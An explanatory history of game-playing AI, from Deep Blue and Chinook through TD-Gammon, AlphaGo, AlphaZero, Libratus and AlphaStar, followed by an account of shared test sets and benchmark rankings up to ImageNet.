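Deep Blue began with Hsu, a graduate student who wanted to see what would happen if he made a machine like Belle a thousand times faster. He designed a chip that generated chess moves, and an early version of his first machine, ChipTest, examined 50,000 positions a second, according to *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov* (1997). Its successor, Deep Thought, searched about 700,000 a second. In 1988 it beat Bent Larsen, the first grandmaster to lose to a machine in a regulation game. Programs had been able to beat grandmasters at five-minute chess since 1977, because even very strong players make simple mistakes when they have to hurry.

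Regan contrasts two forecasts from 1990 about what more speed would do. The team behind the rival machine Hitech concluded from its self-play experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Hsu's team expected a basic search of 14 or 15 plies to reach a rating of 3400. The actual outcome fell between the two forecasts.

Kasparov had won both games of a short match against Deep Thought in 1989. Hsu and two colleagues moved to IBM, and *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) recounts that the team then spent seven years preparing for another match. It took place in Philadelphia in February 1996. Deep Blue could by then examine about 100 million positions a second, and it won the first game. NPR's *A supercomputer beat a human chess champ 30 years ago* describes this as the first regulation game a world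 champion had lost to a computer. The score was level after four games, but Kasparov had worked out the machine's weaknesses by then and easily won the last two, for a final score of 4–2. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admits that after the match he told an introductory class on artificial intelligence that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

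Deep Blue's developers needed fifteen months to produce the 1997 machine, which had 30 processors and 480 chess chips and sustained a search speed of 200 million positions a second. In a 12-ply search, one processor examined the first four plies, all 30 shared the next four, and the chips searched the last four. The number of positions grew about a thousandfold at each stage, so each ply multiplied the work by between five and six, roughly as the alpha-beta arithmetic predicts. Along forcing lines, such as checks and captures, the search could reach 40 plies.

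The 1996 defeat convinced the team that the machine had gaps in its chess knowledge, and Hsu believed that doubling its speed would not have been enough. They therefore put knowledge ahead of speed when they redesigned the chip. To evaluate king safety before castling, for example, the chip calculated how safe the king would be on the king's side, on the queen's side and in the centre, then combined the three results according to how easily the king could castle. The programmers could also change the weight of each feature from software, and they did so between games. They estimated that more programming could have made the system two to four times faster, but chose to spend the time on chess knowledge.

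The games are weak evidence that Deep Blue improved between the two matches. Regan's grading of its moves gives a rating of 2915 ± 200 for the match it lost, slightly higher than for the match it won. Its score rose from 2 points out of 6 to 3.5, which corresponds to about 180 rating points, but a difference of that size could easily be chance over so few games.

A hardware bug led to a better test early in 1997. It slowed a single chip to between 7% and 14% of its normal speed, about the search speed of the fastest commercial program on a PC. The team played the chip against two of the top PC programs and it won all ten games, which puts it at least 200 rating points ahead with about 95% confidence. Both sides examined positions at roughly the same rate, so the advantage seems to have come from better evaluation and search. But Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000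 instructions to do what the chip did for one position. Even the slowed chip was therefore doing the work of a computer that ran several billion instructions a second, far more than the PC could, and this special hardware made the better evaluation fast enough to use.

### Faster machines or better programs

In the years after 1997, hardware and software are easier to tell apart, because strong programs began to run on very modest computers. Regan rated these machines by the quality of their moves:

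| Year | Machine | Opponent | Score | Rating from moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Belle | US Open players | 5.5/10 | 2180 ± 300 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | Long Beach players | 5.5/7 | 2780 ± 230 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov | 3.5/6 | 2850 ± 190 |
| 2005 | Hydra | Michael Adams | 5.5/6 | 3160 ± 115 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | 4/6 | 2985 ± 160 |
| 2009 | Pocket Fritz | Mercosur players | 9.5/10 | 2905 ± 165 |

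Pocket Fritz ran on a mobile phone. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about one ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate, yet by this measure it played at least as well. The two ratings are not perfectly comparable, because Pocket Fritz's opponents were much weaker than Kasparov, which may have made good moves easier to find. Even so, the gap in search speed is so large that much of Pocket Fritz's strength must have come from better software.

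Much of the improvement came from a return to selective search, in a safer form than the one programmers had abandoned in 1969. Under late move reductions, a program ranks the moves using its previous, shallower search, then searches the first few to full depth and the rest less deeply. The null-move method lets one side move twice in a row. If that side is still losing, its position is probably hopeless and the program need not search it further. Both methods can miss things, but they discard a move only after some searching, whereas the early programs often judged a move by its appearance. With such methods, each extra ply can multiply the work by less than two, compared with about six for alpha-beta alone.

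How much a faster computer helps depends on how the program searches. If each extra ply multiplies the work by six, a machine fifty times faster searches about 2.2 plies deeper. If each extra ply only doubles the work, the same machine searches about 5.6 plies deeper, although those plies help less because the program examines many moves only briefly. The gains from hardware and software therefore don't simply add up, and any division of credit between them is partly arbitrary.

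Cross-tests give a rough idea of how much software and hardware each contribute. In a match Regan describes, a current program on a smartphone easily beat a program ten years older running on hardware fifty times faster. Fifty times the speed is 5.6 doublings, so at 53 points each, ten years of better software outweighed a hardware advantage of nearly 300 points. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring Hardware Overhang*, estimated that the modern program Stockfish would have reached Deep Blue's level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. But nobody could have written Stockfish in 1994, because its programmers needed fast computers to set the weights in its evaluation, which they did by testing versions against one another in enormous numbers of games. Some of the gain attributed to software in these tests is therefore due to faster hardware.

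Two broader studies reached similar conclusions. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) estimated that chess programs improved by around fifty Elo points a year over four decades, and found the data consistent with hardware causing about half of the improvement, though the estimates were very noisy. Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso, in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), looked at chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power accounted statistically for 49–94% of the improvement in these fields, and steady improvement required exponentially more computing power. Their figures may overstate hardware's contribution, because programs and computers improved over the same years, and a statistical fit can easily attribute the shared trend to computing power. An even split between hardware and software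 seems a reasonable guess for chess overall, with hardware probably mattering more up to Deep Blue and software more since.

Chess programs were rated about 1400 in 1970 and 2750 in 1997, and the best are now above 3500 on lists that rank programs against each other, an average rise of nearly 40 points a year. The recent ratings come almost entirely from games between programs, so they are only loosely tied to the scale used for human players.

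### Draughts, from Chinook to a solution

Search can go further in draughts than in chess because the game is much smaller. Draughts has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, against Shannon's estimate of roughly 10^43 for chess. Players must also capture when they can, which often leaves only one or two legal moves.

In 1989 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta began work on a draughts program called Chinook. It used alpha-beta search, a hand-tuned evaluation function, and large endgame databases. A computer builds such a database by working backwards from positions in which the game is over. A position is a win if any move leads to a loss for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent. Positions that never get either label are draws. When the search reaches a position in the database, the program uses the stored result instead of an estimate.

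Thompson had already shown with Belle how hard such perfect play is for people. Chess players believed that a king and queen could easily beat a king and rook, as long as the rook had to stay near its king. Thompson's database showed that the rook could often move away from its king safely and delay defeat for up to 31 moves. In 1978 he challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win the ending against the database. According to Regan, Browne failed at his first attempt but, after studying, captured the rook at his second on the fiftieth move, the last the rules allowed.

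Chinook's strongest opponent was Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor who had lost fewer than ten games since 1950. In 1990 Chinook came second to him in the American championship, which earned it the right to play for the world title. The draughts federations refused to approve the match. Tinsley wanted to play, so he gave up his title, and the federations created a separate man–machine championship. Tinsley won the first match, in London in 1992, by four games to two with 33 draws. His score of 52.6% corresponds to an advantage of only 18 rating points, so three years after the project began, Chinook was very close to the best player in the world.

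Chinook and Tinsley met again in Boston in 1994. After six draws, Tinsley withdrew because he was ill, and Chinook became champion by forfeit. Tinsley died of cancer the following year. Chinook kept the title in a match against Don Lafferty, the next-best player. But it had never beaten Tinsley in a completed match, and its later results against other players could not settle which of the two had been stronger.

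Schaeffer then set out to solve the game. By 2007 his team had a database of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, and a search from the opening position that connected to it. *Checkers Is Solved*, published in Science that year, proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The search had to examine only about 10^14 positions, a tiny fraction of the game's total, because proving that a player can always draw requires only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. Alpha-beta works for the same reason. The project took eighteen years, for most of which the program had no human rivals left, and used up to 200 computers at once.

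### Racing fruit flies

In the mid-1960s the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence. Geneticists study drosophila, the fruit fly, because it is simple and breeds fast, and the idea was that chess would similarly teach researchers about thinking in general. McCarthy (1990), in *Chess as the Drosophila of AI*, suspects that Kronrod was defending himself against physicists who resented the computer time he spent on chess. After Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had bred fruit flies for racing. They would have had some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

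McCarthy complained that the chess programs of 1997 rejected the same moves millions of times. Early programs had chosen which moves to consider, and an early Soviet program could also reject a move by analogy with one that had failed in a similar position. People also divide a position into parts and think about each separately, which programs had never been able to do. He argued that on a board 32 squares wide, people would play almost as well as before, but programs would be unable to search deeply. He wanted tournaments to severely limit computation, for example to one second per move on a single design of machine, so that programmers could win only by having better ideas.

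Ensmenger, a historian, makes the same criticism. Minimax was easy to program and hard to break, and it played better with every new computer. Chess also had ratings, tournaments and a huge number of recorded games, so researchers could show progress every year while other parts of artificial intelligence struggled. He argues that this success drew effort away from more general methods and produced little theory. IBM took Deep Blue apart after six games, and Ensmenger adds that researchers never learned enough about how it worked. That point is a little harsh, since Hsu published a detailed description of the chips in 1999.

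McCarthy believed that programs could reach champion level with far less computation than Deep Blue used, and Pocket Fritz proved him right twelve years later. This happened without the limits he had asked for, because programmers competing to win had returned to selective search on their own when they found it won more games. Competition may have delayed that idea, but it doesn't seem to have blocked it for good.

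It is less clear that chess helped other fields. Regan argues that the advances spanned several areas of computing, from search methods to massively parallel machines, but most of his examples show chess programmers using ideas and hardware from the rest of computer science, and few show other fields borrowing from chess. In 1999, the uses Hsu had in mind for Deep Blue's technology were a chess chip for consumers and the Japanese board game shogi. Shannon had thought a chess program would help with machines that translate languages, compose music and route telephone calls, but modern translation and music systems owe very little to minimax.

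Kasparov instead defends chess as a laboratory for studying thought, which he considers still useful now that machines dominate the game, and he points to the self-taught program AlphaZero. Regan also hopes that strong programs will help explain human error, since they can grade millions of decisions that people made under pressure. Such research would use chess much as Kronrod suggested, but it needs programs far stronger than the people it studies.

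## Machines that learn by playing themselves

A search program needs an evaluation function, and people wrote and tuned most of those described so far. A program can also set the function's weights itself by playing games against an opponent and adjusting the weights based on the results.

Apart from the cost, a champion would be a poor opponent for a weak program, because the program would lose almost every game and the results would show little about which changes had helped. If every game has a winner, the information one game gives about a small change in strength is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the program's chance of winning. This is 0.25 against an equal opponent but only about 0.01 against one rated 800 points higher, so it would take about 25 games against the stronger opponent to learn as much as from one game against an equal.

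In self-play, a program learns from games against copies or earlier versions of itself. Its opponent is always about as strong as the program and improves along with it. But the program may only be getting better at beating itself, so someone still has to test it against other opponents from time to time.

### Samuel's draughts program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, completed his first learning program for draughts in 1955. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a later version that selected sixteen terms from a list of 38 to score positions. Samuel fixed only the value of being ahead in pieces. If he had given that term the wrong sign, the program would have learned to give its pieces away.

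The program played as two opponents, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case Alpha had got stuck with weights that no small change could improve. Alpha chose each adjustment by comparing its score for a position with the score that a search gave one move later. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, so Alpha gave more weight to the terms that had favoured the position.

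Samuel expected Alpha to win less often as it learned, because Beta was improving too. In his first series of 28 games, Alpha won six of the second seven but only two of the last seven. Yet Alpha's play went from extremely poor to what observers called better than average over the series, so a self-play score is a poor measure of progress.

In 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM's newsletter described as one of America's foremost players. Jonathan Schaeffer was much less impressed in his account, reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. Nealey had not yet won even his state championship. According to analysis by Schaeffer's program Chinook, the game was a draw until Nealey moved the last piece guarding his back row, and Samuel's program later made a blunder that would have let him draw after all. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966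 the program lost all eight games against the two contestants for the world title, and a year later Samuel wrote in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that it still could not outplay masters.

By then many people believed that computers had mastered draughts, and researchers largely ignored the game for 25 years. When Schaeffer asked a Canadian funding council in 1992 why it had rejected his draughts project, a member asked him whether Samuel hadn't already solved the game thirty years earlier. A famous win over a human had probably slowed the development of draughts programs.

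### A short match in a game with dice

Backgammon players race their pieces around a track according to rolls of two dice. There are 21 different rolls and about twenty ways to play each, so every ply multiplies the number of positions by about 400. This makes deep search impractical, so a program depends almost entirely on its evaluation function.

On 15 July 1979 in Monte Carlo, Hans Berliner's program BKG 9.8 beat Luigi Villa, who had just become world champion, by 7–1. The score counts points (Berliner, 1980, *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*), and one win can be worth several because players can double the stakes during a game. BKG won four of the five games.

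Berliner did not think his program was better than Villa. BKG had the better dice, and it made two potentially serious mistakes in the third game but got lucky. He later tested it on the 80 positions in which Villa's move had not been forced. It chose the same move as Villa in 51, a clearly better one in one, and a clearly worse one in seven. Berliner did not feel qualified to judge the other 21. He also estimated that a good intermediate player would win a seven-point match against a world-class player about a third of the time. A program as good as Villa would win half the time. That is only 1.5 times as often, so BKG's win is very weak evidence that it was as good as Villa rather than a good intermediate player.

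Berliner designed BKG's evaluation function by hand over several years, so the program did not learn from its games. The next leading program acquired its evaluation function differently.

### TD-Gammon

At IBM in the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro trained a neural network to evaluate backgammon positions. A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable weights, and this one turned a description of the board into estimates of how likely each side was to win. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains the training method, which resembles Samuel's. If the program puts its chances at 60% and then, one move later, at 70%, the first estimate was probably too low, and the program can correct it without waiting to see who wins. After each move, every weight w changes by

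change in w = α × (Y(t+1) − Y(t)) × (g(t) + λg(t−1) + λ²g(t−2) + …)

Y(t) is the estimate at move t. The gradient g(t) is the rate at which that estimate changes as w increases. The learning rate α keeps each step small, and λ, a number from 0 to 1, controls how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y(t+1).

Suppose a much simpler program estimates its chances as Y = 0.5 + 0.05a + 0.10b, where a is the number of points it is blocking with two pieces each, and b is the number of enemy pieces it has just hit and sent back to the start. In three successive positions, it blocks one point, then blocks two, then breaks up both blocks to hit two pieces, so its estimates are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. In this example, α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5.

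The last two estimates differ by 0.10. The gradient for the weight on a is a itself, which was 2 in the second position and 1 in the first. That weight therefore rises by 0.1 × 0.10 × (2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.025, from 0.05 to 0.075. The weight on b does not change, because b was zero in both positions. The program would now rate the second position at 0.65 and the first at 0.575. Before the game has ended, it has learned to value blocking more, because blocking led to hits.

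Tesauro's network started with random weights, so its first games were aimless and could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit enemy pieces and protect its own. After 200,000 games, a network given only the raw board position was about as good as Neurogammon, a program Tesauro had trained on experts' moves. He then added the expert concepts he had built into Neurogammon, and the result, TD-Gammon, was better than any earlier program.

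| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points lost | Points lost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Three leading players | 51 | 13 | 0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Top players at the World Cup | 38 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 2.1 (by 1995) | Bill Robertie, former world champion | 40 | 1 | 0.03 |

IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* gives the 1992 result as 19–19 in games won. The program lost by seven points overall because its opponents' wins were worth more.

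The steady improvement in the table could be luck. With doubling, a single game's result typically varies by around three points, so an average over 40 games is uncertain by about half a point per game. Expert analysis is better evidence. Kit Woolsey, one of the top-ranked players, checked the difficult decisions in dozens of TD-Gammon's games with rollouts, in which a computer plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls. He concluded that its positional judgement was far better than his own, though he could still beat it on technique in some simple endings. In a longer test in 1998, the program lost to the world champion by only 8 points over 100 games, according to the encyclopaedia entry *TD-Gammon*.

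Robertie thought BKG would have lost 0.3–0.4 points per game to world-class players and TD-Gammon 1.0 about 0.2–0.25, while version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point of the best players. This rough comparison, based on one expert's judgement, suggests that programs gained little more than a tenth of a point per game in the twelve years before 1991 and about twice that in the next four.

In 1997 Peterson still called backgammon the one major success for automated learning in games. Tesauro thought the dice had helped by forcing the program into varied positions. A program learning chess or Go by playing itself might keep repeating a narrow set of games and settle on a bad strategy that happened to work against itself. Dice also ensured that even randomly played games eventually ended, and they made a position's true value change smoothly, which is easier for a network to learn. But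 self-play left gaps even in backgammon. One developer told Peterson that expert opponents could steer a program into situations that had never come up in training.

### Monte Carlo tree search in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player has about 200 legal moves in a typical position, compared with 37 in chess, which makes search harder but not impossible. A perfectly ordered alpha-beta search running at Deep Blue's speed, with three minutes a move, could look ahead about 13 plies in chess and 9 in Go.

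The evaluation function was the bigger problem. Counting pieces gives a fair idea of who is winning at chess, but a stone in Go may become useful only a hundred moves later, and a player with less territory often has better prospects. According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Kocsis and colleagues, 2012), the best formulas judged positions at a beginner's level. Searching nine plies ahead helps little if the program can't tell which of the resulting positions is good. The Taiwanese industrialist Ing Chang-ki offered about $1.5 million for a program that could beat strong human players without a handicap, but when the offer expired in 2000, no program was close to winning it.

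Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers introduced in 2006, does without an evaluation function. The program judges a position by finishing the game from there many times with largely random moves and counting the wins. It repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves through the tree of positions stored so far.
2. On leaving the tree, play quick, partly random moves to the end of the game.
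3. Record the result at every stored position along the way.
4. Add the first new position to the tree.

The program must decide how often to try moves that look bad, since a good move may simply have been unlucky. In one common version it picks the move with the highest value of

W/N + C × √(ln T / N)

where W is the number of wins after that move, N the number of times the program has tried it, T the total number of trials from that position and C a constant. Suppose move A has won 60 trials out of 100 and move B 5 out of 10, with C = 0.5. A's value is 0.60 + 0.11 = 0.71 and B's is 0.50 + 0.34 = 0.84, so the program tries B next. If B keeps losing, its bonus shrinks and the program returns to A. The tree therefore grows deepest along the best lines, and the program spends little time on the rest.

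Amateur Go players have kyu ranks, which count down to 1, and then dan ranks, which count up. Each step is worth about one handicap stone, a free stone that the weaker player puts on the board before the game. Before 2006 the strongest programs ranked 6 kyu on a popular Go server. About five years later the program Zen ranked 4 dan, a rise of nine ranks that put it in the top 5% of players there. Programs also needed fewer stones to beat professionals:

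| Year | Program | Professional opponent | Handicap stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan | 9 |
| 2009 | MoGo | Zhou Junxun | 7 |
| 2010 | Zen | Aoba Kaori | 6 |
| 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki | 4 |
| 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui | 0 |

These are selected wins against opponents of varying strength, so the table gives only a rough idea of the trend.

### AlphaGo

Google's AI company DeepMind kept the tree search and added learned networks. As Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, explain, the training had three stages:

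- A policy network, which gives each legal move a probability, learned to predict the moves of strong players from 30 million positions. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.
- A copy of that network then improved by self-play. It faced randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, so it could not specialise in beating the latest one. It ended up winning more than 80% of its games against the original, and without any search it won 85% against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 games before every move.
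- A value network learned to predict who would win from a given position, which was the evaluation function that Go had lacked. When the team trained it on whole human games, it mostly memorised the results. They therefore had the improved policy network play itself, and took 30 million positions, each from a different game.

AlphaGo's search gives each move a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the program has tried it. AlphaGo therefore starts with the moves a strong player would consider. It scores each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick playout. The network trained to imitate people guided the search better than the stronger one improved by self-play, probably because people consider a wider variety of moves.

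On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. When the team gave the opponents four free stones to make the games closer, AlphaGo still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, one of the two strongest commercial programs. That result puts Crazy Stone about five ranks behind. Extra hardware explains only part of that gap. A version of AlphaGo with 22 times as many graphics processors won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, an advantage of about one rank. But the older programs did not use graphics processors, so the comparison slightly overstates the new method's advantage.

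AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, behind closed doors in October 2015 and won 5–0. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. In five informal games at a faster pace, it won only 3–2. Fan held the second-lowest of the nine professional ranks, so these results did not show that AlphaGo could match the best players.

Lee Sedol, the winner of eighteen international titles, lost 4–1 to AlphaGo in Seoul in March 2016. That 80% score corresponds to an advantage of about 240 rating points for AlphaGo, but one more win for Lee would have reduced the advantage to about 70. The program had larger networks than in its previous match and had trained further by self-play. DeepMind later estimated that it had gained about 600 rating points between those two matches. In 2017 a newer version beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0.

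### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in October 2017, learned without human games. It started from random play and received only the rules and the positions of the stones. DeepMind also dropped the quick playouts and combined the policy and value networks into one.

The network learns from the results of the search. In each position, the network assigns probabilities to the moves, and the search improves these probabilities by examining where the moves lead. The program uses the improved probabilities to choose its move. Afterwards, it adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to those from the search, and its estimate of the winner closer to the actual result. A better network makes the next search better, which in turn produces better probabilities for training the network. Random variation in the choice of moves leads the program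 to explore different positions, as dice did for TD-Gammon.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee, and after three days and 4.9 million games it beat that version 100–0. A larger network that trained for 40 days won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals.

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go, with almost no changes for each game. DeepMind reported that it overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours, the shogi program Elmo after two, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee after thirty. These times are short partly because about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated the games, doing in four hours what would take one chip more than two years.

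### Hidden cards and real-time play

Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so a program that always makes the same move with the same hand gives away information about its cards. It has to mix its moves unpredictably, in the right proportions. Poker programs learned these proportions by playing themselves, using a method called regret minimisation. The regret for an action is how much better the program would have done by choosing it. Suppose a program loses a point at rock-paper-scissors by playing rock against paper. Paper would have drawn, so its regret is 1, and scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. Next time, the program plays paper with probability one third and scissors with probability two thirds. It adds up its regrets over many games, and in a two-player game like this its average strategy approaches one that no opponent can beat in the long run.

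Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University used this method in Libratus, which played two-player no-limit Texas hold 'em. In January 2017 it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands by 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands, a big blind being the larger of the two compulsory opening bets. The university's previous program, Claudico, had lost a similar match in 2015 by 9.2 big blinds per hundred hands. The organisers dealt each hand to two professionals, giving one the cards that Libratus held against the other, which cancelled much of the luck. The match between Villa and BKG had no such safeguard and lasted only five games. Libratus used its human opponents' play in only one way, by calculating better responses each night to the bet sizes they had used most often against weak spots in its strategy.

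StarCraft II is a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time, seeing only the parts of the map near their own units. A program that learns the game only by playing itself tends to cycle through the same strategies, because one strategy beats a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. DeepMind's AlphaStar first imitated human games and then trained in a league of programs, some of which existed only to find weaknesses in the others. In matches that DeepMind made public in January 2019, it beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each.

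Many players thought the matches were unfair. AlphaStar could take in everything visible on the map at once, while its opponents had to move a camera. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional. Critics replied that the average was the wrong measure because the program issued accurate commands in battles in bursts no person could match, while many human clicks do nothing useful. The critics had the better argument, because those bursts won fights that good strategy alone would not have won. A newly trained version that had to use a camera then lost a live game to Komincz, but one game is weak evidence that the camera made the difference.

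Later in 2019, DeepMind tested a version in anonymous online games, restricting it to a camera view and 22 actions in any five seconds. It rated above 99.8% of ranked players, an excellent result under much fairer conditions, but it still did not match the best professionals.

### When a new method produces a jump

AlphaZero is the best comparison because it applied one method to several games. In a match of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. That is a score of 57%, or an advantage of about 52 rating points. Chess programs had been gaining nearly 40 points a year, so the new method's lead was equal to a little over a year of ordinary progress. This figure is rough, because the two programs ran on very different hardware and draws are common at that level, but the lead was much smaller than the gap in Go.

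The difference probably lies in what had limited the older programs. Chess programs already had serviceable evaluation functions, and each faster computer let them search deeper. Go programs had no such function, so extra speed helped them much less until playouts, and then value networks, gave them a way to evaluate positions. In backgammon, too, search could not make up for poor evaluation. Deep Blue, by contrast, used mostly the same software techniques as programs of twenty years earlier and won mainly because it was faster, according to the Computer History Museum. That account understates the work on its evaluation function, but Deep Blue's rating did stay close to the existing trend.

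Even in Go, the jump looks smaller on closer inspection. Programs went from needing nine handicap stones against a professional in 2008 to four in 2012, and in early 2015 they still needed three or four against the top players. At that pace, they would have drawn level with professionals sometime between 2015 and 2020, depending on which of these games one counts. The win over Fan Hui was therefore early, but perhaps not by much. AlphaGo also had forerunners. A University of Alberta timeline lists two networks for predicting expert moves, one that DeepMind published in December 2014 and one from the University of Edinburgh in February 2015. Progress departed more clearly from the earlier trend after the Fan Hui match, when programs went from beating a lower-ranked professional to far surpassing every human player within two years. Some of the jump must also be due to DeepMind spending far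 more on computers than the small teams that had built earlier Go programs.

Self-play also needs a game that a computer can simulate quickly and score exactly. TD-Gammon played about 300,000 games in a month on one workstation, and AlphaGo Zero played sixteen times as many in three days. Tesauro warned that this advantage might disappear outside games, such as in financial trading, where a program has only a limited record of past prices to learn from.

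Challenges did little to inspire these methods. Tesauro built TD-Gammon to study learning rather than to win at backgammon, and Ing's prize had expired six years before Monte Carlo tree search appeared. The match against Lee may have sped up DeepMind's work, since it set a public date only months after the win over Fan. But DeepMind arranged that match once it had a program that could beat professionals, so most of the improvement came before the challenge.

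## Shared test sets and public rankings

Unlike board games, transcribing speech, translating a letter and naming the object in a photograph have no rule for deciding who won. For decades, researchers in these fields judged programs mostly by watching demonstrations. One language researcher, in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), remembers the old performance metric as "Oh my God it does that?" The common task method replaced such reactions with a shared dataset, a fixed metric and a public ranking, and most AI benchmarks now use some version of it.

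### How the common task method works

A common task usually runs like this:

1. An organiser picks a narrow task and collects examples with correct answers, such as recordings and their transcripts.
2. The organiser publishes most of the examples as training data and hides the answers to the rest, which form the test set.
3. The organiser fixes a metric, usually a single number such as the percentage of words a program transcribes correctly.
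4. Competitors build programs with the training data, and a referee scores them automatically on the test set.
5. The organiser publishes a ranking, and competitors explain their methods so that others can copy them.

The test answers must stay hidden, or a program could memorise them. A program that only stored every training example would get them all right but be useless on new ones.

In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician David Donoho calls this method, combined with a focus on prediction, the "secret sauce" of machine learning. His list of the method's components ends with the referee, whereas *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) counts the public ranking as a separate component.

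Because scoring is automatic, a speech program can face thousands of recordings in an afternoon, and its builders can detect small improvements and keep them. The linguist Mark Liberman, whom Donoho follows closely, concluded that progress on common tasks usually comes from many small steps. He also found that error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year towards a floor, which depends on the task and the quality of the data. As a formula,

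error after t years = floor + (starting error − floor) × (1 − r)^t

where r is the yearly rate of improvement. Suppose errors start at 45%, the floor is 5% and r is 20%. Errors fall to 37% after one year, 18% after five and 9% after ten. The first year removes eight percentage points and the tenth only one, although the rate of improvement never changed.

### How it changed AI research

In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, compared the attraction of speech recognition to that of schemes for "turning water into gasoline". *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) reports that American funders largely avoided the field until 1986, apart from one DARPA programme in the early 1970s. DARPA did give a few elite AI laboratories millions of dollars a year with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work, so they judged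 it partly by how nervous a speaker seemed and how the other grantees reacted.

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed a contest in which programs would transcribe recordings they had not encountered before. The team with the most accurate program would win the grant, and all entrants would have to share their methods. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, between two programs. Carnegie Mellon's program used hand-written rules. The program from the company BBN used a hidden Markov model, which learns from recorded examples to estimate the sequence of sounds most likely to have produced a given signal. The statistical program unexpectedly won by a narrow margin. The next year five more teams entered, and it won decisively.

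Hidden Markov models, a statistical method, had been around since the 1960s, and linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". The contest settled which of two existing methods worked better, at a time when computers and recordings had become plentiful enough for the statistical one to work. There were no earlier scores on the same recordings, so the contest cannot show whether progress in speech recognition sped up.

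Shared datasets soon spread to other problems. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts that a graduate student, David Aha, put a collection of them online. In 1993 Bell Laboratories released MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Eventually researchers could hardly publish at the main machine-learning conferences without a record score.

Koch and Peterson think this had drawbacks for the field. DARPA, and later companies, chose the problems, and researchers came to value accuracy over other qualities. In papers, tables of final scores mostly replaced learning curves, which show how accuracy rises with the number of training examples and so favour programs that learn from little data. Koch and Peterson argue that this led to a "monoculture" of ever-larger neural networks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), summarising their work, notes that several rival methods declined quickly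 around 2014.

Some of those rivals presumably faded because they were worse. But a ranking by accuracy alone favours whichever method gains most from extra data and computing power, much as chess tournaments favoured brute-force search. Chess programmers returned to selective search once it won games. A method whose main advantage is that people can understand its decisions can't return in the same way, because the ranking measures only accuracy.

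Donoho credits the method more than most do, holding that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied it systematically. Backgammon is an exception, since TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself, without any shared dataset. His argument also has a selection problem, because organisers can only set a common task where correct answers are cheap to collect and easy to score, and such tasks are probably easier for machines to learn anyway.

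### ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs in nearly 22,000 categories. Its builders took the categories from an existing database of English words and paid online workers to check the labels. From 2010 to 2017 the organisers held a yearly contest using 1,000 of the categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) compares this contest with the leading earlier one, which in 2010 had 20 categories and about 20,000 images. ImageNet's contest that year had more than 1.4 million images.

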